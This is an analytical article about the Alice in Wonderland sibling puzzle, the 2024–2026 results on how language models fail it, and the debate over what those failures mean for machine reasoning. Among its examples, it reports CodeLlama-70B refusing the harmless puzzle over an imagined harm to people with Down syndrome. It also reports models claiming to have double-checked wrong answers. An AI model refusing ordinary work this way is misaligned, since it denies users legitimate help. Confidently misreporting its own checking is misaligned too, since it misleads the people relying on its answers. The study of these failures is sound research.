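# How Marianna Nezhurina's "Alice in Wonderland" results were received in the debate over AI reasoning

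## The puzzle, the 2024 results and the first press coverage

The Alice in Wonderland (AIW) problem is a short question used to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model is told that "Alice has N brothers and she also has M sisters" and asked how many sisters Alice's brother has. In June 2024 four researchers reported that most of the leading models usually got it wrong, although the same models had high scores on much harder tests. Technology sites covered the finding within days, and people have since disagreed about what it implies for machine reasoning.

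Marianna Nezhurina found the question and ran the first tests. She works at LAION, a German non-profit that provides datasets and models, and at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, part of a large public research centre in western Germany. Jenia Jitsev led the project, and the other co-authors were Mehdi Cherti and Lucia Cipolina-Kun, who was also at the University of Bristol.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues first described their work in *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), a preprint, which is a paper posted online before other scientists have reviewed it. Their peer-reviewed journal version, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, appeared in January 2026 and gives the 2024 scores in their final form.

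### The question and the test

Suppose Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters. Each brother then has 7 sisters, the same 6 plus Alice. In general, if Alice has M sisters, each of her brothers has M + 1, assuming all the children share the same parents. The number of brothers doesn't affect the answer. The tempting wrong answer is 6, which repeats the number of sisters given in the question and leaves out Alice.

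The idea for the puzzle came from maths-olympiad tasks for children aged 7 to 10, but Nezhurina and colleagues wanted something even simpler. They began with a version that had 4 brothers and 1 sister, which they expected current models to solve easily. Most models struggled, and small changes to the numbers greatly affected the results. After some experimenting, the team settled on four variations.

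| Variation | Alice's siblings, in the order the question gives them | Correct answer | Answer that leaves out Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers, 6 sisters | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 sisters, 4 brothers | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 brothers, 1 sister | 2 | 1 |

They chose the numbers so that a model would be unlikely to reach the right answer through arbitrary arithmetic on the two figures given. Variation 3 is the only exception, since 4 + 1 gives the correct answer, 5.

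The models received each variation with three kinds of instruction. The standard prompt (a prompt is the text a model receives) asked for a solution and a final answer in a fixed format. The "thinking" prompt also asked the model to think carefully and double-check the path to the solution. The "restricted" prompt allowed only the final number. Models do part of their computation in the text they write, so this last prompt served as a baseline for what they could do without writing out their steps.

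Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a single reply proves little. The team therefore collected at least 30 replies for every combination of model, variation and prompt, and calculated the correct response rate, the share of replies with the right answer. If X replies out of n are right, the estimate is p = X/n and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate near one half, the standard deviation is about 9 percentage points with 30 replies and about 6.5 with 60, so chance could easily produce a gap of ten points between two variations but not a gap of ninety.

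The team kept the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, low at 0.1. A low temperature can push rates towards the extremes, because a model that gives 6 a somewhat higher probability than 7 will print 6 nearly every time. Nezhurina and colleagues ran control experiments with other settings and found the same main pattern.

### The scores

The three best models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, with an average correct response rate of 0.589, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, with 0.507, and OpenAI's older GPT-4, with 0.480. Every other model in the main comparison scored below 0.4, most of them far below. Meta's Llama 3 8B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B were close to zero. Cohere's Command R+ and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B, which their makers had promoted by citing benchmark results, gave no correct answers. These averages exclude the restricted prompt. Including it changes the top three scores to 0.65,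 0.43 and 0.37 respectively, so numbers quoted for the same model can differ.

In the preprint, Nezhurina and colleagues estimated that a model that knew only that the answer was a small number, from 0 to 10, would guess correctly about one time in ten. Many of the models did no better than this, though the best three did considerably better.

Llama 3 70B had a reported score of 93% on GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level maths word problems, but only about 5% on the AIW problem. Its predecessor, Llama 2 70B, scored lower on GSM8K (57%) but higher on AIW (30%). Nezhurina and colleagues concluded that standard benchmarks fail to detect a basic weakness and cannot rank models properly.

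All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The version of GPT-4 was from June 2023, Claude 3 Opus from March 2024 and GPT-4o from May 2024. As of the end of 2026, they are several generations old.

### Why the swings matter more than the averages

GPT-4's average correct response rate was 0.480, but its accuracy varied widely between variations of the puzzle. Over 60 trials per variation, it was right almost every time with 4 brothers and 1 sister, and almost never with 4 sisters and 1 brother. The pattern held under all three prompts. Apart from singular and plural, the two questions differ only in that "brother" and "sister" are swapped.

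Nezhurina and colleagues put more weight on this fluctuation than on any average. The four variations have the same structure and difficulty, so a solver that had grasped the rule (her sisters, plus Alice) should do about equally well on all of them. A jump from near 0 to near 1 means that something irrelevant to the solution decided the answer, whereas if GPT-4 had been right half the time on every variation, the cause could have been carelessness or a puzzle near the limit of its ability. They treat the jump as a failure of generalization, the ability to solve new instances of a problem and not only those that resemble the training data.

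The wrong answers also followed a pattern. On the variation with 4 sisters and 1 brother, GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B most often answered 4, which leaves out Alice. Simply adding the two numbers would have happened to give the right answer, 5. Asking many times and taking the majority answer, a common remedy for unreliable models, would have produced the same mistake on this variation.

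A few attempts at home, or a screenshot, could not settle whether the researchers were right, because the result depended on which version of the puzzle was used. Someone who gave GPT-4 the version with 4 brothers in 2024 would have seen repeated correct answers and could reasonably have concluded that the researchers were wrong, while someone who tried the version with 4 sisters would have come away sure that they were right.

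Four variations are few, and Nezhurina and colleagues name the lack of diversity among them as a key limitation of the work. The fluctuations show up mainly in the stronger models, because a model that scores close to zero on every variation can't fluctuate much. The researchers did rule out the most trivial explanations by testing the models on easier control problems about the same family, which the models mostly handled well.

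### Confident wrong explanations

The models' replies rarely expressed doubt. Nezhurina and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus the version with 4 sisters and told it to double-check its work. In one reply they reproduce, it reasoned in numbered steps that the brother belongs to the same family and that all of Alice's sisters are his sisters too, so he has 4. It added, "I've double-checked the reasoning and can't find any mistakes in the logic." Llama 3 70B called the version with 4 brothers a classic lateral thinking puzzle, counted Alice as her own sister, and wrote out a drumroll before answering that each brother had one sister.

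Weaker models made worse errors. Command R+ called the answer "one sister" definitive and free of ambiguity. When the researchers asked it to give three different solutions and choose among them, it gave three wrong ones and chose one. Another of its replies raised the possibility that some of the sisters might identify as non-binary. CodeLlama-70B refused to answer, saying the question might harm a person with Down syndrome, although the question doesn't mention anyone with the condition. The researchers call such passages confabulations, meaning plausible-sounding explanations with no sound reasoning behind them.

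These are selected examples, and in their preprint Nezhurina and colleagues say only that the confident tone occurred "most of the time". The failure to self-correct seems to have been more general. They report that when they asked models to reconsider wrong answers, in most attempts the models readily agreed but did not find the mistake. For an ordinary user that is arguably worse than the low scores, because the wrong answers came with the same orderly working as the right ones.

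### "Latently present", but fragile

The preprint's full title includes the phrase "complete reasoning breakdown", but its discussion section qualifies this. Even the poor performers occasionally gave a correct answer with correct reasoning, and the large models did so fairly often. For instance, when Alice had 3 brothers and 3 sisters, Claude 3 Opus named one of the brothers Bob, gave him Alice's 3 sisters, and then corrected the count to include Alice. Its failed reply followed nearly the same steps but lacked this final correction.

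From such cases Nezhurina and colleagues inferred that the ability to reason is "latently present" in the models. They argued that a model might reach the right number by chance, but not along with a complete and valid derivation. In their view, the models lack control over this ability, so the good answers are lost among bad ones. In the journal version, they still hold that reasoning in the larger models can work, but that it is fragile and small changes to the problem disrupt it.

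The argument is good evidence against the view that the models were only guessing, but weaker evidence of a general ability to reason. A model could have picked up two habits from its training text, copying the number of sisters and adding the person in the question, with the particular numbers affecting which one it used. That would produce valid derivations on some variations and confident errors on others, which is what the team observed. Whether the second habit counts as reasoning depends partly on how the word is defined. The team's claim was more moderate than the paper's title, and most of the early coverage repeated the stronger claim in the title.

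### The first press coverage

The original June abstract may be part of the reason. It is still on the project page, and it describes a dramatic breakdown, overconfident wrong answers, and the failure of the usual fixes, but mentions neither the fluctuations nor the latent ability. Nezhurina and colleagues later rewrote it to put the fluctuations first, but a reporter working from the June version would have missed what they came to regard as their main result.

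Futurism, a technology news site, ran its story on 9 June 2024, five days after the preprint. *Researchers*, an article on Mind Matters, quotes the story at length. Mind Matters is the news site of the Walter Bradley Center, an American institute committed to the idea of human exceptionalism. In these extracts, the reporter, Maggie Harrison Dupré, explains the puzzle correctly and notes that the paper has "yet to be peer-reviewed". Dupré mentions that the researchers changed the numbers, but not how this affected the scores, and dwells on the bizarre explanations. Dupré writes that models told of their errors "became indignant and doubled down". The preprint supports the doubling down, but the researchers describe models that eagerly agreed to check again, which fits poorly with indignation.

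Mind Matters also noted that the paper was not yet peer-reviewed, and added its own conclusion that "we certainly don't want chatbots joining committees to address real-world problems". It referred readers to an earlier article arguing that chatbots do not understand words in any meaningful sense. The Alice results do not support such broad conclusions. They concern one family of small puzzles and a particular set of models, and the authors thought that some of those models could reason.

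The Decoder, a news site about AI, gave a more detailed report. It included GPT-4o's score of about 0.6, the mismatch with benchmarks and, at length, the "latently present" passage. It also connected the result with the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that a model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother yet fail to name her son. It did not mention that the paper was a preprint, and two details were inaccurate. It attributed the swings in GPT-4's and Claude's results to the exact wording of the prompt, but the striking swings came from changes in the numbers and order of the siblings. It also wrote that only GPT-4o performed above chance, which assumes a 50 percent chance of guessing correctly. Chance was roughly one in ten, so GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were far above it too.

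The German technology site heise online judged the models most harshly. Its article *Reasoning Fail* says in the subheading that researchers have "once again proven" that current models are "simply not good at logical thinking". It cites the "stochastic parrot" metaphor, from a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, according to which language models only reproduce what they have picked up. On that view the failure is unsurprising, and heise online contrasted it with vendors' big promises about reasoning. This framing was the site's own and fits poorly with the preprint, since the researchers had expected the models to succeed and thought that reasoning was present in them. The article mentions that GPT-4 and Claude 3 sometimes answered correctly but omits the fluctuations, the latent ability and the lack of peer review. The English text, including its quotations, is translated from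 German. It says the researchers called the deficit dangerous, but the passage it quotes in support describes it only as "dramatic".

The most complete account was the researchers' own Jülich press release of 23 July 2024, which Helmholtz reprinted as *AI study reveals dramatic LLMs reasoning breakdown*. It covers the fluctuations, the latent ability and the lack of peer review, and uses Llama's drumroll as its example. But it gives no figures for the fluctuations, so a reader could not tell that one model had gone from almost always wrong to almost always right. It stresses the average instead, under the heading "More than every second answer wrong". In the release, Jitsev says the team was "overwhelmed by discussions and inquiries", and Helmholtz links to a long argument about the paper on the forum Hacker News.

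### Three readings

In the debate that followed, people interpreted the results in three main ways. One interpretation was that the failures reveal a basic deficit in how language models reason, which high benchmark scores had hidden. Nezhurina and her co-authors held a mild form of this view, in which the models can reason but do so unreliably. Critics of AI hype, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argued the point more forcefully, and the metaphor of language models as parrots implies that they do little or no reasoning.

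Others argued that the puzzle is a riddle whose phrasing invites a slip, and that the slip shows little about reasoning in general. Nezhurina and colleagues anticipated this objection. In the preprint's introduction, they concede that earlier failures of language models often went away after a better prompt, repeated runs with a majority vote, or a request to check the answer, which raises the possibility of a "minor issue" rather than a real deficit. They also describe their problem as having "a light quiz style". The usual remedies did not work in their tests, but that alone does not rule out the wording as the cause.

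The remaining reading is that the failures were real but temporary. The preprint's results could support this, since the few models with respectable scores were mostly the largest, and no small model came near them. If that trend continued, or if developers found a better way to train models to reason, later systems would solve all four variations, and the results would describe only the technology as it stood in mid-2024.

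## Whether the wording of the question caused the failures

In the week the preprint appeared, commenters on the internet forum The Motte were arguing about whether puzzles of this kind are fair to language models. In the forum's weekly open discussion, *Culture War Roundup for the week of June 3, 2024* (2024), one commenter had given GPT-4 an altered version of the river-crossing puzzle, in which the traveller can carry two things at a time and the feed eats the chicken. GPT-4 gave the solution to the standard puzzle and broke the new rules on its first step. Another commenter, who had needed four readings to understand the puzzle, complained about people who ask AI questions "worded in a tricky way that most humans would screw up" and then treat the errors as proof that AI is far dumber than humans. Elsewhere in the thread, someone claimed that 75% of economics PhD students and professors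 had failed an easy question about opportunity costs because of its strange wording.

The AIW problem doesn't state that the children share both parents, and only the word "she" shows that Alice is a girl. It also states how many sisters Alice has, which a model could mistakenly copy as its answer. If these features misled the models, the results would reflect a badly written question more than weak reasoning.

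### Half-siblings and Alice's sex

Strictly speaking, the question has no single answer, because Alice's brother could be a half-brother with other sisters of his own. Nezhurina and colleagues state in their paper that the solution assumes shared parents, but they left this out of the prompts. A model could reasonably decline to answer on these grounds. When a writer for SQLServerCentral, a site for database professionals, tried an Alice question on a DeepSeek model, its reply ended with "Cannot determine".

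However, half-siblings don't explain the answers the models usually gave. The most common error was M, the number of Alice's own sisters. Alice is at least a half-sister to her brother, so for him to have exactly M sisters, exactly one of Alice's sisters would normally have to be unrelated to him, which is an odd family to assume by default. The Claude 3 Opus reply quoted earlier counted all of Alice's sisters as her brother's sisters too, but left out Alice. In the forum thread *Julia has two sisters... AI "reasoning". Something to laugh about today*, a model's reply to a near-identical question went through several readings of "Julia has two sisters" and concluded that her brother had three sisters.

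The researchers also wrote a version without a family. In AIW Friends, Alice has some male and some female friends, and the model must say how many female friends a male friend of hers has. The researchers added a sentence specifying that "all mentioned persons are friends with each other and have no other friends aside". This removes the ambiguity about who is related to whom, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus still had correct response rates above 0.3 on some variations and close to zero on others.

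To test whether the models had missed that Alice is a girl, Nezhurina and colleagues added the words "Alice is female" to the original question and called the result "Alice Female Power Boost". Average scores rose, but GPT-4o's results varied widely with the numbers used. It was right almost every time when Alice had 2 sisters and 4 brothers or 1 sister and 4 brothers, and did far worse on the other two variations.

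The researchers took the rise in the averages as further evidence of fragility, since the three added words only repeated information already given by "she". But the rise also partly supports the critics, because it suggests that the original wording probably did lower the scores. The added words may have helped by emphasizing the girl, whom the models tended to leave out of their counts. The rise doesn't show that the wording caused the fluctuations, which remained after the change.

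### Why a shared ambiguity cannot explain the fluctuations

GPT-4's correct response rate was close to 0 with 4 sisters and 1 brother and close to 1 with 4 brothers and 1 sister. If the unclear wording is the same in all four variations, a model should misread each about equally often and score about the same on each. Misreading the question half the time would explain GPT-4's average of 0.48 quite well, but it would also predict a score near one half on every variation.

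The wording could still have caused the failures if the numbers affect how a model reads it. For instance, "4 sisters" might suggest a group of four girls that includes Alice, in which case her brother has 4 sisters. "1 sister" can hardly include Alice, because she would then be her own sister (although Llama 3 70B once read it that way). A model that included Alice only in the group of 4 would fail with 4 sisters and succeed with 1, as GPT-4 did. This is probably the best version of the ambiguity objection, and one of the control problems tests it.

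The low temperature may also have exaggerated the fluctuations. If a model is choosing between two answers, a temperature of T raises the odds between them to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.1, odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1. A model that would score 60% on one variation and 40% on another at a temperature of 1 could therefore score about 98% and 2% at 0.1. This calculation fits best when the model prints a number without any working. The main pattern held at other settings, so the temperature probably didn't create the fluctuations. But a jump from near 0 to near 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the model fully understood one variation and didn't understand the other at all.

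### What the control problems rule out

The three control problems begin with the same kind of sentence about Alice's N brothers and M sisters as the original problem, and only the question at the end differs.

| Question | Correct answer | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | See that the sisters share their brothers, then repeat a number |
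| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Add the two numbers |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Infer from "she" that Alice is a girl, then count her with her sisters |

The team ran 60 trials for each variation of each control problem. Models that had scored close to zero on the AIW problem did well on these controls, and the fluctuations mostly disappeared. GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B gave no wrong answers on the variation of the first question where the answer was 5. When asked how many siblings there were in a family where Alice has 4 sisters and 1 brother, GPT-4o and GPT-4 again made no mistakes, while Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B made some.

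These results make it unlikely that the models failed because they couldn't read the numbers, didn't know what brothers and sisters are, or couldn't add. But a model could answer the first question by copying a number and the second by adding the two numbers given, so good scores on these questions are weak evidence that it understood how the family members were related.

The question about girls is more informative. It uses the same pairs of numbers as the AIW problem and has the same correct answers. In one variation the opening sentence is also identical: "Alice has 4 sisters and she also has 1 brother." A model that counted Alice among the 4 sisters would answer 4 to both questions. But the stronger models usually answered 5 when asked about girls and 4 when asked about the brother's sisters. They evidently treated Alice as a girl who was not one of the 4 sisters, which largely rules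 out confusion on either point as the cause of the failures.

NuminaMath-7B, a small mathematics model that won an AI contest with olympiad-style problems in July 2024, was an exception. It scored close to zero on the AIW problem and much better on the controls, but its results on the question about girls varied widely. The researchers still concluded that its basic skills were intact, which seems too generous. Trouble counting Alice as a girl remains a possible cause of this model's failures.

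A critic could also fairly point out that "in total" encourages a model to count everyone, a cue the AIW problem lacks. None of the controls requires the model to switch from Alice's point of view to her brother's and add Alice to the count, so the model probably fails at that step. The controls narrow down where the failure occurs but don't explain it. In the press release that Helmholtz reprinted, Jitsev called for further research into "how and why" reasoning breaks on such easy problems.

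### Whether the models mistook it for a riddle

Another possible explanation, suggested by GPT-4's mistake on the river puzzle, is that a model matches the question to a familiar riddle and gives that riddle's answer. Llama 3 70B's output did describe the Alice question as a classic puzzle, and riddles about siblings with a small catch are common.

One of them is nearly the Alice question in reverse. Sally has three brothers, each brother has two sisters, and the question is how many sisters Sally has. The answer is one, because Sally is one of the two. *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong and The problem with Multiturn conversations* (Pedro, 2025), a post on the blog of a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, describes trying this question on GPT-4o. The model got it right in one conversation after failing before. These are single attempts, so the difference may only be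 due to randomness in the replies.

A model that confused the Alice question with the Sally riddle should subtract one from the number of sisters, so with 4 sisters and 1 brother it would answer 3. In the 60 replies that Nezhurina and colleagues plotted for each model on this variation, GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered only 4 or 5. Claude 3 Opus sometimes answered 3, but most often 4. Confusion with the Sally riddle therefore can't be the main cause of the failures, though the models could have learned some other pattern from riddles in their training data.

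### Room to write out the working

The main averages exclude replies to the restricted prompt, which would be an unfair test of a model's reasoning because it left no room to work through the problem. The fluctuations also appeared under the other two prompts.

But a model allowed to show its working may not do so. The supplement to the journal version gives the average reply lengths, and those for GPT-4 are surprising.

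| Model | Restricted prompt | Standard prompt | Thinking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87 characters | about 300 | about 470 |
| Claude 3 Opus | about 150 | about 390 | about 780 |
| GPT-4 | 13 | 14 | 13 |
| Command R+ | 14 | 14 | 43 |

The answer line the researchers asked for is 13 characters long with a one-digit number. GPT-4 was therefore writing little or nothing else, even when the prompt told it to think carefully and double-check. That may be why its results looked so similar under all three prompts. The short replies also weaken the paper's best-known example, GPT-4's jump from near 0 to near 1, because they contained almost no written reasoning. Command R+, which never got the answer right, also wrote very little.

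The instruction to give the answer in a fixed format may have encouraged these short replies. The researchers ran control experiments without it and report that the models behaved the same way, but they give no figures. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did write out their working, and their results still fluctuated strongly, so the finding doesn't depend on GPT-4. The gap between variations for GPT-4o was 0.67, which is smaller than GPT-4's but still far too large to be chance.

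### Whether a better prompt would help

One commenter on The Motte recommended telling the model to read a riddle word by word and "consider the possibility of a trick". GPT-4o solved a slightly clarified version of the river puzzle with this prompt. The commenter then found that GPT-4o could also solve it without the prompt, so the test couldn't show that the prompt had helped.

Nezhurina and colleagues tried several prompts on the Alice question. The thinking prompt did better on average than the standard one, but adding "step by step" to it made little difference. Another prompt told the model to approach the problem as "a very intelligent, accurate and precise scientist". Llama 2 70B gave a wrong answer to it and described that answer as the result of careful analysis.

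Nezhurina and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the question with letters, and most models failed to give the general answer, M + 1. They tested base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chat assistants, and their performance collapsed similarly. When asked to rewrite the question as a database problem, Mistral's models often did so correctly, although they almost never answered the question itself correctly. This suggests that those models could extract the family relationships from the wording but did not use them reliably when answering.

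None of the prompts printed in the journal version warns the model about a trick, so a warning might have raised the scores. The closest to a hint was "Alice is female", which improved the averages but didn't remove the fluctuations. A more direct hint, such as a reminder to count Alice, might well have worked better, but it would also have supplied the one step the models kept missing. A user who knew to give that reminder would have little need for the model's answer.

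### Four variations and no human baseline

The test's design leaves some objections open. Nezhurina and colleagues used only four variations, all with numbers below 7, and chose them after "rounds of experimentation" with different numbers and orders. They wanted to rule out lucky arithmetic, but by then they already knew how much the numbers mattered, and choosing questions after seeing results can make an effect look more typical than it is. A random sample of number pairs would have been more convincing.

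The order in which the siblings are mentioned also changes along with the numbers. Two variations mention brothers first and two mention sisters first, so a difference between two variations can't always be attributed to the numbers alone. But order is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the "Alice is female" test GPT-4o did well on one variation of each order and badly on the other. Brothers outnumbered sisters in both variations it did well on, but four cases are too few to establish a rule. In a later, harder problem about circles of colleagues, Nezhurina and her co-authors changed only one number, and GPT-4o's results still fluctuated strongly.

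It is less clear how far the finding extends beyond these puzzles. The researchers compared their results with GSM-Symbolic, a test by Mirzadeh and colleagues that varies the details of school maths problems. GPT-4o's results on that test varied by only 0.07. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect the variation was small because models had seen similar maths problems in training. Alternatively, the Alice question may have an unusually tempting wrong answer, and models may be steadier on most other simple problems. Nezhurina's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

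The papers also include no data on how well people do on the problem. The researchers write that adults can solve it easily, "and arguably even children", and The Decoder repeated a similar assumption. This is plausible, but people make mistakes on short questions too. The writer for SQLServerCentral could imagine humans making this mistake, but expected them to catch it quickly once someone pointed it out. A commenter on The Motte made the same distinction between GPT-4 and a high-school student. Nobody in these sources tested this. Giving each of the four variations to a few dozen people would show how often they forget to count Alice, and whether they too forget her more often when she has 4 sisters than when she has 1.

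## Whether newer models answered the criticism

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, less than three weeks after the preprint appeared. Nezhurina and colleagues found that it answered all four variations of the AIW problem correctly almost every time, while Claude 3 Opus had been right only about half the time. The new model did equally well when the researchers replaced Alice with Bob.

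In September, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. It answered correctly at rates close to 1 on every variation of the original question and of two further versions. In a later comparison on three newer problems, o1-preview and its successor o3-mini averaged above 0.7, with "only weak fluctuations", according to the researchers, while the largest conventional models stayed below 0.2. People who had expected developers to fix the weakness could cite the scores of these two reasoning models, both released within eight months of the preprint.

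### The contamination argument

Nezhurina and colleagues accepted the scores but suspected contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data. A model that has trained on a question and its answer can answer it correctly without being able to solve a new question of the same kind. The AIW problem was already public when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, so a fair test needed a version that had not yet been published.

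The researchers used AIW Ext, which begins "Alice and Bob are sister and brother." In one variation, Alice has 3 sisters and Bob has 6 brothers, and the model must say how many brothers Alice has. The answer is 7, Bob's 6 brothers plus Bob himself. As in the original, the solver must add the person left out of one of the given numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates of correct answers fell sharply on this version.

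Nezhurina and colleagues then tested whether contamination could produce such a pattern. They fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that had scored close to 0 on the AIW problem, on all four variations of the problem mixed with general instruction data. Afterwards the model scored close to 1 on most of the variations and did well on the version with Bob in place of Alice, but it still failed on AIW Ext.

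The experiment shows that training on the question can produce near-perfect scores without teaching a model to handle a close variant. It doesn't show that this happened to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data the researchers couldn't inspect. Two models can have the same pattern of scores for different reasons. A useful control would have been to fine-tune Llama on other family puzzles, without the AIW problem, and see whether the same gap appeared. If it did, ordinary but narrow learning would explain Claude's scores just as well as leaked questions do. The researchers call leakage only "one possible explanation".

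The timing also makes direct leakage less likely. Large models take months to train and test, so a question published in early June could hardly have entered the main training data of a model released on 21 June. The journal version dates the problem's release to May, which adds little time. The question could still have been added during the last rounds of fine-tuning, or the data could have contained older puzzles of the same type.

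Claude 3 Opus's results are a bigger challenge to the argument. The model came out before the AIW problem, so it can't have trained on it, but it also had low rates of correct answers on AIW Ext. This suggests that AIW Ext is harder, at least for Anthropic's models. The arithmetic is the same, but AIW Ext divides the information between two named people and asks about brothers instead of sisters. Some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop may be due to that added difficulty.

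Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did better on a harder question, AIW Plus, which asks how many cousins Alice's sister has. In one variation, Alice's family has three children. Her mother's childless sister has 6 nephews and nieces, 3 of whom are cousins. Her father's brother has 5 nephews and nieces, 2 of whom are cousins, and 2 sons of his own, for a total of 7 cousins. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to 0.4 on AIW Plus, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus scored below 0.2. The researchers suggest that exposure to AIW problems may have helped here too, but a real improvement seems at least as likely.

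### Reasoning models on newer problems

To reduce the risk of contamination, Nezhurina and colleagues left the original question and AIW Ext out of their main tests of reasoning models and used AIW Friends, AIW Plus and a problem about two circles of colleagues instead. They also let the reasoning models write up to 32,000 or 43,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 2,048 for conventional models.

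The reasoning models clearly beat the conventional ones, but many did worse on AIW Friends than on much harder mathematics. The table shows their scores on AIME 2024 (an American competition for strong high-school students), MATH-500 (a set of advanced high-school problems) and AIW Friends.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 0.647 | 0.890 | 0.698 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.798 | 0.973 | 0.588 |
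| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 0.700 | 0.945 | 0.537 |
| o1-mini | 0.636 | 0.900 | 0.529 |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 0.690 | 0.900 | 0.070 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 0.726 | 0.943 | 0.003 |

DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, solved 97.3% of the MATH-500 problems but answered AIW Friends correctly only 58.8% of the time. Its accuracy still varied widely when the numbers in the question changed, so the 2024 finding wasn't limited to models that wrote out little reasoning before answering.

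Some of the other scores are hard to explain as differences in general ability. s1.1-32B was trained on only 1,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, yet it did better than DeepSeek-R1 on AIW Friends. R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, which also learned from a larger model's reasoning, scored only 0.003 on AIW Friends. Guessing would score 0.1, so the model probably repeated the same mistake. Because it scored 0.943 on MATH-500, it may have one specific fault rather than a general inability to reason.

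The phrase "only weak fluctuations" understates how much o3-mini's performance varied. In the colleagues problem, Alice has 3 male and M female colleagues, and Bob has 2 female colleagues and 1 male colleague. Within each of their circles, everyone is a colleague of everyone else, and a woman called Matilda belongs to both circles. The model must say how many female colleagues Matilda has. They are Alice and M − 1 other women in Alice's circle, plus 1 woman in Bob's, so the answer is M + 1.

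According to the supplement to the journal version, o3-mini was right more than 90% of the time when M was 1 and less than 10% of the time when M was 6. For o1-preview, the rate fell from above 80% to below 60%. The swing for o3-mini was almost as large as GPT-4's in 2024, but it did not show in the average over three problems.

The wording could have contributed more to this swing than it did in the original question. A solver has to notice that Matilda is already one of Alice's M female colleagues. This is easy to see when M is 1, because Alice's only female colleague must be Matilda. When M is 6, a model could mistakenly add her as a seventh. A count of o3-mini's wrong answers would help show whether it made this mistake.

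### Fair caution or a shield

Nezhurina and colleagues add that contamination "cannot be excluded" for models with closed training data, such as o1-preview and o3-mini. That is true, and it is a fair caution for questions already online. But outsiders can't exclude contamination for any closed model, so the same could be said of every future success. If only failures count as evidence, no result from a closed model can weaken the researchers' thesis.

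The essay *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* openly adopts a similar rule. It lists several tasks that models failed and says that later success on them would be "zero evidence" that language models can reach artificial general intelligence, partly because developers might fix those particular failures.

A pass on a leaked question is still weak evidence that a model reasons reliably. Suppose a reliable model passes 95% of the time, and an unreliable one passes 80% of the time because the question has leaked. A pass then favours reliability by 95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1. If the question is new and an unreliable model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass favours reliability by 9.5 to 1. These percentages are invented, but the calculation shows why success on a new question should count for much more.

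The researchers wrote the colleagues problem after they had seen o1-preview solve AIW Plus, so o1-preview can't have trained on it. The model was still right more than 80% of the time on the variations where it did better, though training on similar puzzles might explain that.

The results for o1-mini also count against leakage as the main explanation. OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview on the same day, but on most variations of AIW Plus, o1-mini scored below 0.2 and o1-preview scored close to 1. If leaked copies had produced o1-preview's score, o1-mini would probably have benefited too. Its small size would not have prevented this, since even Llama 3.1 8B could learn the original question from examples.

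Despite the caveat, Nezhurina and colleagues call o1-preview a clear exception and describe its performance on most of their problems as robust. They also cite the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that a claim should be open to refutation, and ask for new benchmarks designed to refute companies' claims about their models. The same principle applies to their own thesis. A good way to test it, using their method, is to write a new problem after a model comes out and check whether the model's scores hold steady across variations of the problem.

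The researchers designed the colleagues problem to be harder because o1-preview had solved the earlier ones. If they write a harder problem whenever the best model passes, they will probably find a failure eventually, but each failure will be less relevant to the simple question they started with.

### How the claim changed

The title of the work became milder as these results came in. In June 2024 Nezhurina and colleagues used the phrase "Complete Reasoning Breakdown" in the title. They changed this to "Severe Generalization and Basic Reasoning Deficits" for a workshop at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The title of the January 2026 journal version refers to detecting "generalization deficits" and uses the word "reasoning" only to name a type of model.

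The abstracts changed in the same direction. The first two described a breakdown in "all" leading models claimed to have strong abilities, while the journal version says "most". The workshop abstract reported that asking models to write out their steps or reconsider wrong answers did not help. The journal abstract omits this and reports that reasoning models clearly outperform conventional ones. It limits the finding of strong overconfidence to conventional models.

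These changes fit the evidence, and newer models' results probably made some of them necessary. But the journal version is not consistently milder. Its closing impact statement still says that current models "are not capable of strong generalization and robust reasoning", which is hard to reconcile with its own description of o1-preview.

The older claim also still appears in recent papers. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (April 2026) cites the work under its "complete reasoning breakdown" title. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (February 2026), a survey, illustrates errors on maths word problems with the reply in which Claude 3 Opus double-checked its work and still answered 4. The survey's table labels the model only "LLM", so a reader could easily take the mistake of a model from March 2024 as typical of models two years later.

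### Where the published scores stop

The newest model in the journal version's dated list is o3-mini (31 January 2025), which was almost a year old when the article appeared. There seem to be no published AIW scores for any leading model from late 2025 or 2026, so the results can't show whether the fluctuations persist in current systems.

Informal trials provide only weak evidence. One internet commenter gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the version with 3 brothers and 6 sisters, and it correctly answered 7. The model's written reasoning described the question as a classic riddle. That might mean it had trained on the AIW problem, but Llama 3 70B had used a similar phrase in 2024 when it answered incorrectly.

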